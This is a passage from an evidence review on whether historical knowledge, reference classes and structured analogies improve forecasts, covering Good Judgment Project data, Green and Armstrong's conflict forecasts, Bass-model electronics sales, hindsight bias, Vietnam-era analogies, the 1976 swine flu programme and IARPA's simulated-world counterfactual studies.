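Reference classes had the best score and were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better forecasts. The political principles made no detectable difference as a group, even after Chang and colleagues left out "other perspectives", which was linked to worse forecasts. The gains from training were also smaller in the two years after the project added the political lessons than in the two years before, but the questions and many of the forecasters had also changed. The limited evidence therefore favours counting past cases over studying how institutions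 and leaders behave, even though a historian would probably have more to teach about institutions and leaders.

This evidence is weak, as the row for post-mortems shows. People conduct a post-mortem after a forecast has gone badly, so the bad score led to the tick rather than the reverse. Reference classes may have a similar problem, because base rates are easiest to find for events that almost always or almost never happen, and those events are easy to forecast. Chang and colleagues label these scores as adjusted for difficulty, but they look like raw scores, because trained forecasters' adjusted scores that year averaged close to zero and every figure in the table is well above that.

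Forecasters rarely reported using reference classes, ticking that box on fewer than 9% of their explanations, although the course taught the method first. Those who ticked no box did better on average than those who ticked at least one, scoring 0.37 against 0.42, where lower is better. Chang and colleagues warn that their design cannot show what each principle contributed, because the project taught them as a package.

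Forecasters who returned for another year had already worked on dozens of questions and seen the outcomes, but this experience alone did not make them significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39. Forecasters who revised their estimates on each question more often tended to be more accurate, and in two of the four years a small part of the benefit of training came through this extra revising.

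### Past cases in the forecasters' own words

Ticked boxes record what people believe they did, or would like to have done, so Karvetski and colleagues looked for reference classes in the reasons forecasters wrote down (*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, 2022).

They chose 100 questions from a 2019 tournament and, for each, one explanation that used a reference class and one that did not. A computer program learned which words distinguished the two sets. Words about time, such as "last" and "year", were good clues, as were words about data, such as "average" and "highest". The program then scored every other explanation from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to contain a reference class. These scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the ratings of human readers, so they are a rough measure.

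Karvetski and colleagues first applied it to 27,507 explanations written by 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament. Forecasters who used more reference classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data from 2011 to 2015, the correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature they measured, so if we pick two of the project's forecasters at random, the one who used more reference classes would be more accurate about 60% of the time.

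In the project's fourth year, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the boxes forecasters ticked themselves. The two measures agreed only weakly, at 0.29. Many forecasters seem to have used reference classes without ticking the box, or ticked it without using them. The self-reports had made the link between using reference classes and accuracy look weaker than it was.

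The program is also biased toward long explanations, which got much higher scores than short ones. Length is partly a sign of effort, and length alone had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy in the 2019 data. Reference classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, so effort is probably not the whole explanation. But nobody assigned forecasters to use reference classes, and the good forecasters differed from the others in many ways. For example, superforecasters' explanations averaged 83 words in the project's fourth year, compared with 28 for untrained people working alone.

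Training made people use reference classes more often, but the increase looks small in Karvetski and colleagues' figures, though they call it strong. After they allowed for length, training raised the program's score by 0.02 on its scale from 0 to 1. Trained people also wrote about 16 more words, which added nearly as much again. With a shift this small, reference classes seem unlikely to account for most of the benefit of training. The project's researchers also found a reduction in overconfidence, which may explain more of it.

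Better forecasters also tended to write more about the past, with a correlation of 0.13 in the 2019 data. People who wrote more about the future made slightly worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.09. Training had no effect on how much people wrote about the past, and superforecasters wrote only slightly more about it than others did.

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, found the same pattern on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Among 2,284 people who had explained their forecasts, they compared the 500 most accurate with the 500 least accurate. In one of their examples, a forecaster gave a 5% chance that Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before October 2019, because no North Korean leader had set foot there since the partition of Korea. Zong and colleagues suggest that past events are more reliable evidence than guesses about the future.

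Their result is less solid than it sounds. They ran about 30 tests on the same data, and the link with writing about the past is not statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. The finding that worse forecasters wrote more about the present and the future remains significant. Most people in the two groups had explained only about nine forecasts, so some of the "best" forecasters must have been lucky.

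Both teams measured writing about the past by counting words such as "did" and "ago", so a forecaster who mentions what a minister did last Tuesday scores as high as one who compares a crisis with 1914. The result shows that good forecasters cite past events, but it doesn't show that they know history.

These findings are very limited evidence about technology, which was the subject of only 4% of the questions in the 2019 tournament. Karvetski and colleagues' two examples, a nuclear accident and a deal between broadband companies, both have ample precedent. Forecasters could count earlier accidents on the international severity scale, or look up how often companies in merger talks reach agreement. The summary of CHAMPS KNOW in their paper mentions technologies once, listing them with revolutions as blind spots that upset expectations. The mention comes under "other perspectives", the political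 principle that was associated with worse forecasts. The course taught people to use past cases where they existed, and to be wary of technologies because they could upset expectations based on those cases.

### What a degree changes

An hour's lesson in using past cases can help people judge new technologies only if they can apply it beyond the examples used to teach it. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are a better guide than small ones. After one short session, people used statistical reasoning more often and more skillfully.

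The psychologist Richard Nisbett describes this work in his essay *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*. Some people learned the rule in the abstract, with coloured balls in an urn. Others learned it through everyday problems. In one, a pupil's friends are happier at one of two colleges, but he preferred the other on a one-day visit. His friends' years of experience are a larger sample than his single day, so he should probably listen to them. Both methods worked, and they worked best together. The effects lasted at least several weeks, and people who had learned from examples could apply the rule to problems that looked quite different.

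That is encouraging for history, which also teaches by example, but the experimenters told people what each example illustrated. A history course that covers the failure of the airship without drawing a general rule from it might not have the same effect.

University courses seem to improve the kinds of reasoning they practise. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. One task was to spot a flaw in a piece of evidence. In a problem of this type that Nisbett gives, 138 people join a slimming club and the 81 who stay for three months lose an average of 9.7 pounds. The flaw is that people who were not losing weight may have left. Someone who judges inventions by the ones that got into the history books makes the same mistake. Two years of graduate psychology made students much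 better at seeing such problems, including cases where a base rate mattered. Medical training also helped, but training in chemistry and law did not.

Legal training did not teach students to ask how past cases had been selected, or what usually happens in cases of that kind. This is discouraging because law students spend years studying past cases and arguing over which precedent fits a new one, which is very close to what people do when they compare a new technology with electricity or the atomic bomb.

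*A longitudinal study of the effects of undergraduate education on reasoning* (Lehman and Nisbett, 1993, a reprint of a 1990 paper) followed undergraduates through their degrees. Social science students improved a lot on problems that called for statistics or research methods, and more than students in the humanities and natural sciences. Humanities and natural science students made large gains in conditional reasoning (working out what follows from an "if this, then that" statement), and improved more at it than social science students. Students with higher university entrance test scores improved only slightly more than the others, with a correlation of 0.16.

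Forecasters need statistical reasoning more than deductive reasoning. Someone estimating whether a new battery will replace an old one has to think about rates and samples, and seldom has a firm premise from which to deduce the answer. If these results hold for history in particular, a history degree would mostly improve the kind of reasoning that helps little with forecasts.

People who stay in the humanities for a career don't seem to pick up such rules either. Nisbett and his colleagues gave policy and personal decisions to economists, biologists and humanities professors at the University of Michigan. One question was whether the university had been right to demolish an old hospital that had been expensive to build. The original cost should not matter, because the money is gone whatever the university does. Economists usually applied this rule, but biologists and humanities professors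 applied it much less often, and not much more than their own students did. Many humanities professors must have read of governments that kept paying for a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. A single economics course did not help undergraduates with these problems, but a lesson of less than an hour did. Two weeks later, the researchers telephoned the students, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and those who had taken the lesson still used the rule more than the others.

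The evidence about degrees is weaker than the evidence about lessons, because students choose their subjects and grow up while they study. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) reviews attempts to separate the effect of university from that of age. One of the better studies compared 30 students with 17 similar people who had not gone to university. Both groups improved at critical thinking over a year, the students by 17% more, but with groups this small the true difference could be much larger or close to zero.

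Choice of subject raises the same problem. Inglis and Simpson, in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study*, examine whether mathematics students reason differently from arts students because of what they study or because the two groups already differed in general intelligence. Prinzing and Vazquez, in *Does studying philosophy make people better thinkers?*, discuss the test scores of philosophy students, which are among the highest of any subject on the American law school admission test and the verbal part of the main graduate admission test. Philosophy departments advertise this, but perhaps people who are already good at such tests choose philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez ask philosophers to work with other researchers to collect better data.

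The humanities could still help forecasters in a way that tests of statistical reasoning would miss. Nisbett reports that two years of graduate philosophy made students better at finding damaging objections to a claim, though it did not improve their conditional reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters who weighed conflicting views in their explanations were more accurate. The correlation was 0.20 in the 2019 tournament, slightly higher than the correlation for using reference classes, and 0.28 in the Good Judgment Project, where reference classes had a slightly higher correlation. A history seminar in which students argue over why the First World War began could plausibly teach the same habit, but none of these researchers tested whether it does, or whether students who acquire the habit make better forecasts.

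## Do historical analogies improve forecasts when they are collected systematically?

The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to count past cases, which only works when there are enough of them. Someone judging a new technology may know of only two or three cases that look even loosely similar. She then has to rely on historical analogy, which means inferring something about a present case from one or a few past cases that resemble it.

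A forecaster estimating how quickly people will adopt a new way of paying in shops might recall the credit card. She matches cardholders with the new system's users, and card machines with the equipment shops will need. Credit cards spread slowly at first because shops had little reason to accept them until many customers had one, and customers had little reason to get one until many shops accepted them. She therefore expects a slow start here too. But if the new system works with machines that shops already own, the main cause of the slow start is missing and the analogy will mislead her.

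### Noticing a useful case

Recalling the right case is harder than it sounds. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe a common test, in which researchers tell some people that information they saw earlier might help with a problem and leave others to notice this themselves. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle in which a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once.

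The textbook chapter *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy* reports that about 10% of people solved the puzzle unaided, 30% after reading the story, and 75% to 92% after reading the story and getting a hint to use it. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint made a significant difference. So most people could use the general's solution, but fewer than half of those people thought of it without a hint.

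This result weakens the hope that people will remember past reading when they need it. Someone who read about the telegraph ten years ago is presumably less likely to think of it than the participants were to think of the general they had just read about. The puzzle was also easier than forecasting in one respect, because the experimenters chose a story they knew would fit, while a forecaster who recalls a case still has to work out whether it is the right one.

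Comparing several cases can help people solve new problems. In a 1983 follow-up, Gick and Holyoak had people read two stories with the same kind of solution. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), who extended that work and examined its limits, explain that people can form a general rule from several examples and may apply it to a new problem more successfully than any single example. The rule may also make the examples easier to recall. If the same is true of history, a student would learn more by asking what held back the credit card, the telephone and the fax machine than by reading a separate history of each. But the people in these experiments solved puzzles and did not make predictions.

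### A procedure for collecting cases

Green and Armstrong designed the structured analogies procedure because they suspected that people usually stop looking once they find one case that supports their forecast (*Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, 2004). They give the example of US officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after judging that the most comparable site was Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

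The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, if possible, lists the ways it could turn out.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and matches its outcome to one on the administrator's list.
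5. The administrator derives the forecast using a rule chosen in advance.

Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar as the forecast. They used a rule for this last step because they thought experts had useful knowledge but were bad at combining it.

One form in their paper concerns a takeover battle between two telephone companies, whose names they had disguised. The larger company had refused to buy the smaller one's mobile business and then made a hostile bid for the whole company. The expert who completed the form listed three cases from personal or family experience.

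| Past case | Similarity | Matching outcome for the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | 8 | Succeeds at about the price offered |
| Merger of government agencies | 4 | Succeeds at a much higher price |
| Merger of two facilities | 3 | Larger company buys only the mobile business |

Green and Armstrong's rule gives the first outcome, a takeover at about the price offered. Adding up the ratings for each outcome gives the same answer, with totals of 8, 4 and 3. Dividing probability in proportion to the ratings gives 53%, 27% and 20%. Counting cases gives a three-way tie, because each outcome has one case. If the expert had forgotten the bank takeover, the top-rated case would have been the merger of government agencies. The forecast would then have changed to a takeover at a much higher price, with a probability of 57% under the proportional method.

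The rules can also give different forecasts. Suppose the expert had rated the bank takeover 6 and the merger of facilities had ended the same way as the merger of agencies. The forecast from the top-rated case would still be the price offered, but counting cases (2 to 1) or adding ratings (7 to 6) would give the higher price.

Green (2005) identifies the companies as Alltel and CenturyTel in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. In 2002 Alltel bought only CenturyTel's mobile business, so the case the expert considered least similar was the one with the same outcome. Only one of the 12 structured-analogies forecasts of this dispute was correct.

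### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007) tested structured analogies on the eight disguised conflicts they had used to compare experts with novices. They report that forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. When experts could think of two or more cases and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of the forecasts were right.

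Structured analogies produced more accurate forecasts than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was a nurses' pay dispute, where forecasts from structured analogies were right 57% of the time and those from unaided experts 73%. Most of the overall gain came from two conflicts, a dispute over river water between neighbouring countries (92% against 50%) and a pay dispute in professional sport (57% against 18%). In the other six, the average gain was about five percentage points.

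The two groups were not really comparable, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to them at random. They also counted as unaided 44 forecasts from experts who were asked for past cases but gave none. They argue that this favoured unaided judgement, since these forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones. But it left the structured-analogies group with only the people who could think of a case. In the water dispute, where the method showed its largest gain, all eight "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had tried to think of a similar dispute and failed. That gain therefore comes from comparing people who knew of a relevant case with people who didn't.

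For six of the conflicts, experts who had not been asked for cases also made forecasts. The published percentages imply that, on those six, the experts who were asked for cases, including those who thought of none, were right about 43% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. The method still has an advantage, but of 11 points instead of 14.

The 60% figure is based on only 23 forecasts, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The low end of that range, about 40%, is close to the 39% accuracy of the other structured-analogies forecasts. The expert who filled in the takeover form met both conditions for the 60% group, but their forecast was wrong.

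Perhaps experts who can recall several cases are better forecasters and would have done well without the procedure. Long experience doesn't seem to explain their success, because with structured analogies, specialists with five or more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than those with fewer. But a good memory, careful reading or willingness to spend time on the form could each produce both longer lists and better forecasts. To test whether the procedure itself helps, researchers would have to take experts who can all recall several cases and randomly choose which of them use it.

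When experts could think of only one analogy, their forecasts were right 38% of the time, little better than the 34% for experts who could think of none. Experts with two or more analogies were right 56% of the time.

In 22 forecasts, experts also made predictions that contradicted the analogies they had just written down. They were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Kahneman's textbook team had made the same mistake. The choice of rule mattered too. Green and Armstrong tried four others that used every case, and these were right only 39% or 40% of the time. They had chosen their main rule before testing it, so they did not pick it for its result, but a gap of six points on fewer than 100 forecasts could easily be luck.

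Role-playing, which used no past cases, did at least as well. Green had students act out the negotiations in the same eight conflicts, and their decisions matched the real ones in 62% of 105 simulations. Game theory experts predicted the real decisions 31% of the time. Role-playing might help to predict how governments or rival companies will respond to a new technology, but it can't show whether the technology will work.

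### Investments, policies and a space mission

Another way to use past cases is to collect many more of them and rely less on the ones that come to mind. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this on private-equity investment decisions and found that forming a reference class worked better than using a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. McKinsey, apparently describing the same experiment, says the investors first built a step-by-step forecast for an investment still under way. Investors who plan this way tend to be optimistic, so a reference class could help mostly by lowering their estimates. That would be useful, but it would not show that the investors could tell good investments from bad ones.

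Lovallo and colleagues also compared a new method, similarity-based forecasting, with existing methods of predicting film revenues. Film suits such methods because studios release hundreds of comparable films and the revenues are on record.

Government schemes have fewer close precedents. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) covers two schemes in an EU country. One gave university students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The researchers asked 55 experts five questions, such as what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop (87% did) and how many weeks it would take half of them to join (it took 3.5).

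Twenty experts used their own judgement and were wrong by an average of 95% of the true figure. Twenty others recalled and rated past cases first, and their average error was 87%, though they did worse than the first group on two of the five questions. Both groups also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it only 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% for those using analogies, so thinking about past cases did not reduce overconfidence.

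This was a weak version of the method. The experts recalled an average of less than one case each, and they made the final forecasts themselves, whereas Green and Armstrong had used a rule for that step. Five other experts met, pooled their cases and agreed on forecasts, with an average error of only 43%. But all five were highly experienced, and their individual forecasts before the discussion already had an average error of about 64%. With one group and five questions, it is hard to tell how much the discussion helped.

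We can learn even less from a similar test on a space mission. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real mission to another planet. Every method gave the right answers to two yes-or-no questions, so the methods can be compared only on a third, which asked how many of its scientific objectives the mission would achieve. Choosing from five ranges, the students were right 22.6% of the time unaided and 27.3% of the time when they used analogies two days later.

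These percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44. The number of correct answers apparently stayed the same, and the percentage rose because fewer students took part the second time. Groups of students who pooled their cases were right 57% of the time, which fits four groups out of seven. But the groups had laptops and internet access, so some could have looked up similar missions, or even the mission itself.

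### Forecasting new electronics from old ones

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, ran the test that comes closest to judging a new technology. They used the American sales records of 23 earlier products, including colour televisions, fax machines and cordless telephones, to forecast the sales of 21 products launched after 1995, such as digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones.

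They used the Bass model, a standard formula for how a new product spreads:

new buyers this year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

Here m is the number of people who will eventually buy the product, and Y is the number who already have. The number p measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly they copy earlier buyers. If m is 10 million, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, then 200,000 people buy in the first year and about 274,000 in the second, because the first buyers have begun to influence others. Sales peak after about seven years.

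Before a launch, forecasters have no sales data for estimating p and q, so they borrow the values from older products. Goodwin and colleagues describe how managers planning satellite television had to decide whether it would grow more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and chose cable. The resulting forecasts looked promising, but the researchers who made them checked them against only five observations.

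Goodwin and colleagues tried several ways of choosing p and q. The table shows the average error in annual sales forecasts, as a percentage of each product's average annual sales.

| How they chose p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| Fitted afterwards to the new product's own sales | 14% |
| Best older product, identified afterwards | 30% |
| Five most similar older products | 53% |
| All 23 older products | 53% |
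| Formula relating p and q to product characteristics | 54% |
| Three most similar older products | 59% |
| Single most similar older product | 65% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69% |
| Published averages for electronics (two sources) | 69% and 103% |

Goodwin and colleagues rated similarity on 13 characteristics, including portability, launch date and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy the product. Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Averaging several older products reduced the error, but picking them for similarity made little difference, and using more than five or six added little. In the conflicts, by contrast, the most similar case alone did slightly better than all the cases combined. Perhaps Green and Armstrong's experts were better at judging similarity because many of them had lived through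 the cases they described. Averaging also smooths out the oddities of individual products, which is more useful for forecasting a sales figure than for choosing one outcome from a list.

The matching was unreliable from product to product. Using the three most similar products instead of only the most similar one cut the error from 67% to 29% for smartphones but raised it from 60% to 92% for digital cameras. Before these products had sold, a forecaster could not have known which approach to use for each.

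Averaging the older products also could not correct for the fact that newer products had higher values of q, meaning that their sales took off faster once people began to buy. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and they mention other researchers' view that prices now fall faster. Their formula explained 84% of the differences in q among the older products, but its estimates for the newer ones were too low by an average of 0.26. In the example above, raising q by that amount would move the peak in sales from about seven years to about five. Learning more about the older products would not have helped, because the speed at which all products spread had changed. Goodwin and colleagues recommend using recent products or adjusting q upward, but a forecaster in 1995 could not have known that q was about to rise.

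An average error of about 50% is similar to the 49% found in a 1967 study of 16 firms' forecasts for new consumer products, which Goodwin and colleagues cite. Goodwin and colleagues did not ask managers to forecast the 21 products in their own test, so it can't show whether analogies were better than ordinary judgement.

Their forecasts also had two advantages that a real forecaster would lack. Goodwin and colleagues estimated m, the eventual size of the market, from the new products' actual sales. Companies can survey customers before a launch, but these surveys can be badly wrong, and market size is often what people most disagree about when a technology is new. They also left out older products with fewer than five years of sales figures or with sales that did not fit the model, which they accept favours successful products. Their forecasts concerned how fast a product would spread once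 it had found a market. All 23 products had found one, so they could not help someone judge whether a new device would find a market at all.

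## Why do lessons drawn from the past go wrong?

Goodwin and colleagues' forecasts of electronics sales failed partly because products had begun to spread faster. People can also learn the wrong lesson even from a past case that matches the present well, if they misremember how uncertain the outcome was or misjudge what caused it.

### Knowing how the story ends

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight bias. In the first, people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The fighting could have ended in victory for either side, or in a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome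 had been.

People who knew no outcome gave a British victory an average chance of 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Each of the four outcomes seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened, so the effect did not depend on the outcome being true. Believing an outcome also changed which facts in the account people thought had mattered.

In the second experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. In the third, they guessed how people who didn't know it had answered. They overestimated what they and other people would have known. A reader who doesn't notice that knowing the outcome has influenced her can't correct for it, so she will finish a book about failed airships thinking she would have seen the failure coming.

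Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two failures and one success, a 2021 repeat of the second experiment by Chen and colleagues with 890 people. The wider evidence is firmer and suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of the bias and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who knows the outcome will rate it more predictable than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time.

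In *Bound to Happen*, a 2019 article, Aroop Mukharji and Richard Zeckhauser argue that historians understate how uncertain events were because their job is to explain what happened. They call this explanation bias. Suppose a war broke out only because four independent events all happened, and each had a 70% chance. A historian can explain every step convincingly, and the war will look almost inevitable, but the chance of all four events happening was 24%. A forecaster who concluded from many such histories that similar causes reliably lead to war would be too confident about the next one.

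Tetlock started his forecasting tournaments after watching experts explain an event that none of them had foreseen. He recalls in Tetlock and Labenz's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that in 1984 American liberals feared President Reagan would drive the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. After Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, conservatives said that Reagan had forced the change, and liberals said that a failing economy would have forced it anyway.

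Tetlock also tried to reduce hindsight bias, as he describes in *Counterfactual History* (2015). He asked some forecasters to recall their old predictions, and asked others to think first about how events could have gone differently. The second group remembered their predictions better, so a history book that covers what nearly happened may be better preparation for forecasting than one that explains why things happened as they did. Hedgehogs, the experts with one big theory, were more prone to the bias than foxes.

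### The wrong kind of resemblance

People often fail to think of a useful past case, as Gick and Holyoak found with their puzzles. They can also be influenced by a useless one. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students in a Stanford course on international conflict an account of an imaginary crisis, in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and asked them what the United States should do.

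Gilovich gave every student the same strategic facts but varied some irrelevant details. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US secretary of state during much of the Vietnam war. Students who read the version with echoes of the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than those who read the version with echoes of Vietnam. They apparently did not realise why, since both groups gave about the same ratings of how similar the crisis was to each war.

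This was a small experiment with an invented crisis, and real officials have more time and information. But the same thing can happen with technologies. Hospitals dropped the word "nuclear" from "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging" largely because it frightened patients, although the technique uses magnets and radio waves and resembles bombs and reactors only in name.

Knowing more history may make such mistakes more likely unless people also learn which features of a case matter, and a student can read a lot of history without learning this.

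### Korea in 1965 and influenza in 1976

*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, uses government records to study how American officials chose historical comparisons when they decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials compared Vietnam with Munich, where Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and with the Korean War. George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalation, preferred to compare it with the French defeat in 1954 at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam itself.

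Khong argues that the comparison with Korea mattered most. The United States had saved South Korea from a communist invasion, which suggested that it could save South Vietnam. But China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced north, which suggested that invading North Vietnam would be dangerous. President Johnson chose a policy between withdrawal and invasion, as the comparison implied.

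Ball had pointed out the differences between Korea and Vietnam in a 1964 memorandum. South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight, the United Nations supported its defence, and the enemy had marched across a border. South Vietnam had weak governments and faced a guerrilla war. His objections had little effect. Khong suggests that Korea came to mind easily because it was recent and looked similar, since both were divided Asian countries with a communist north.

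Politicians also cite history to sell decisions they have already made, and in those cases the analogy doesn't affect the decision. Khong argues that analogies did influence officials, because they used them in private as well as in public and the comparison with Korea explains the details of the policy they chose. This is good evidence, though it can't show what the officials would have done without the comparison. Knowing how the Vietnam war ended also makes Korea look like a worse comparison than it did at the time, so Ball's memorandum is valuable because he wrote it before the outcome.

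Officials may also find it hard to give up an explanation they formed early. Tetlock reports that John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, said analysts new to East Germany were the quickest to see that the state was collapsing, and veterans were the slowest. Tetlock compares this with an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture gradually become clear. Those who started with the blurriest version recognised the object later than those who joined halfway through, presumably because they had already guessed wrong. McLaughlin's remark is one official's recollection, but it suggests that long experience with a situation can make it harder to see that it is about to change.

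The American swine flu programme of 1976 is closer to a judgement about technology, since officials had to decide about a new vaccine and a new virus. In February a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests showed that he and several others had a virus that scientists linked to the influenza of 1918, which had killed half a million Americans or more. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, but more than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December, after reports linking it to a rare paralysing illness.

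In *Thinking in Time*, their 1986 book on how officials use history, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May conclude that the memory of the 1918 pandemic had too much influence in the episode. Many of the people involved had grown up with family stories about it. But the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been much milder, and medicine had changed a great deal since 1918. Few of the scientists thought a severe pandemic was likely, but nobody gave the president a probability.

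The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove that the decision to vaccinate was wrong. If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, nine out of ten such programmes would look foolish afterwards, and the tenth might save hundreds of thousands of lives. Neustadt and May's stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on the outcome, is that the officials treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, although they could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

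### History runs only once

Someone might conclude from 1976 that governments should wait for more evidence before acting on a warning. That lesson depends on a claim about what would have happened in other cases if governments had waited. Any lesson about causes includes a claim like this, called a counterfactual. In a medical trial, the patients who don't receive the drug show what would have happened without it. History has no such group, so people have to invent one, and Tetlock calls counterfactuals imaginary control groups.

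Historians disagree about whether to use counterfactuals at all. Tetlock contrasts E. H. Carr, who regarded them as a parlour game, with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who insisted that nobody can say what a cause did without assuming what would have happened without it. Fogel seems right, since historians who avoid counterfactuals still make that assumption without stating it.

People tend to imagine alternative histories that fit their politics. In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Reagan had never been president. Conservatives said it probably would, and liberals said it probably would not. The answers followed ideology so closely that he could have used the question to measure ideology. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died when a gunman shot him in 1981. They disagreed only about what would have happened without him, which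 no evidence could settle.

In a 2001 paper, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts whether events such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the outbreak of the First World War could have turned out differently. Experts who believed in general laws of international politics, for example that nuclear weapons reliably deter war, tended to reject stories in which a small accident changed the outcome. This tendency was stronger among experts who liked firm, simple answers. Such experts could know the missile crisis in detail and still not learn from how close it came to war.

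More open-minded experts made the opposite mistake. Tetlock describes experiments in which people judged when a peaceful end to the missile crisis had become inevitable and when each violent ending had become impossible. The two sets of answers should be consistent, and they roughly were. But after people had thought in detail about violent endings, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer, their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Imagining alternatives had reduced hindsight bias among his forecasters, but it can also make too many things seem likely. Someone who reads a lot about technological near-disasters could end up overestimating the likelihood of every possible disaster.

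People can also use counterfactuals to avoid learning that they were wrong. As *Forecasting Tournaments* explains, forecasters whose predictions fail can say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Someone who predicted in 1960 that nuclear-powered aircraft would replace jets can still say that this would have happened with a little more money. Perhaps it would have, but a person who explains every failure this way will never revise her view of how technologies succeed.

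### Testing lessons in simulated worlds

After an intelligence failure, reviewers often conclude that analysts would have avoided it by, say, checking their assumptions, and such conclusions become standard practice. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US agency that funded the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, acknowledges on its programme page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, that there is little evidence that these are usually the right lessons. IARPA tried to get around this problem by using simulated worlds, which can be run more than once.

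FOCUS was proposed in 2017 and used the strategy game Civilization V, in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Tetlock, who took part, says the game was suitable because chance plays a role and early events affect later ones, as in real history. Forecasters would study a game already played and judge, for instance, whether two civilisations would have gone to war if something had been different. The organisers could then rerun the game with that one change and score the answer against the result.

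IARPA says on its current page that hundreds of people made predictions in such simulations and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. The page gives no accuracy figures to support this. According to Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum*, one contractor had a $4.5 million contract for a method to stop analysts from considering only the path that events actually took. That announcement describes the plan but not its results.

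*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one study from the programme. Teams of three learned one of five simpler simulations, such as the board game Stratego. They also had three hours of training and practice in a method of analysis that involved looking at relevant past cases, setting out the causes, making a forecast, and revising it after discussion. They then spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about what would have happened in three altered scenarios.

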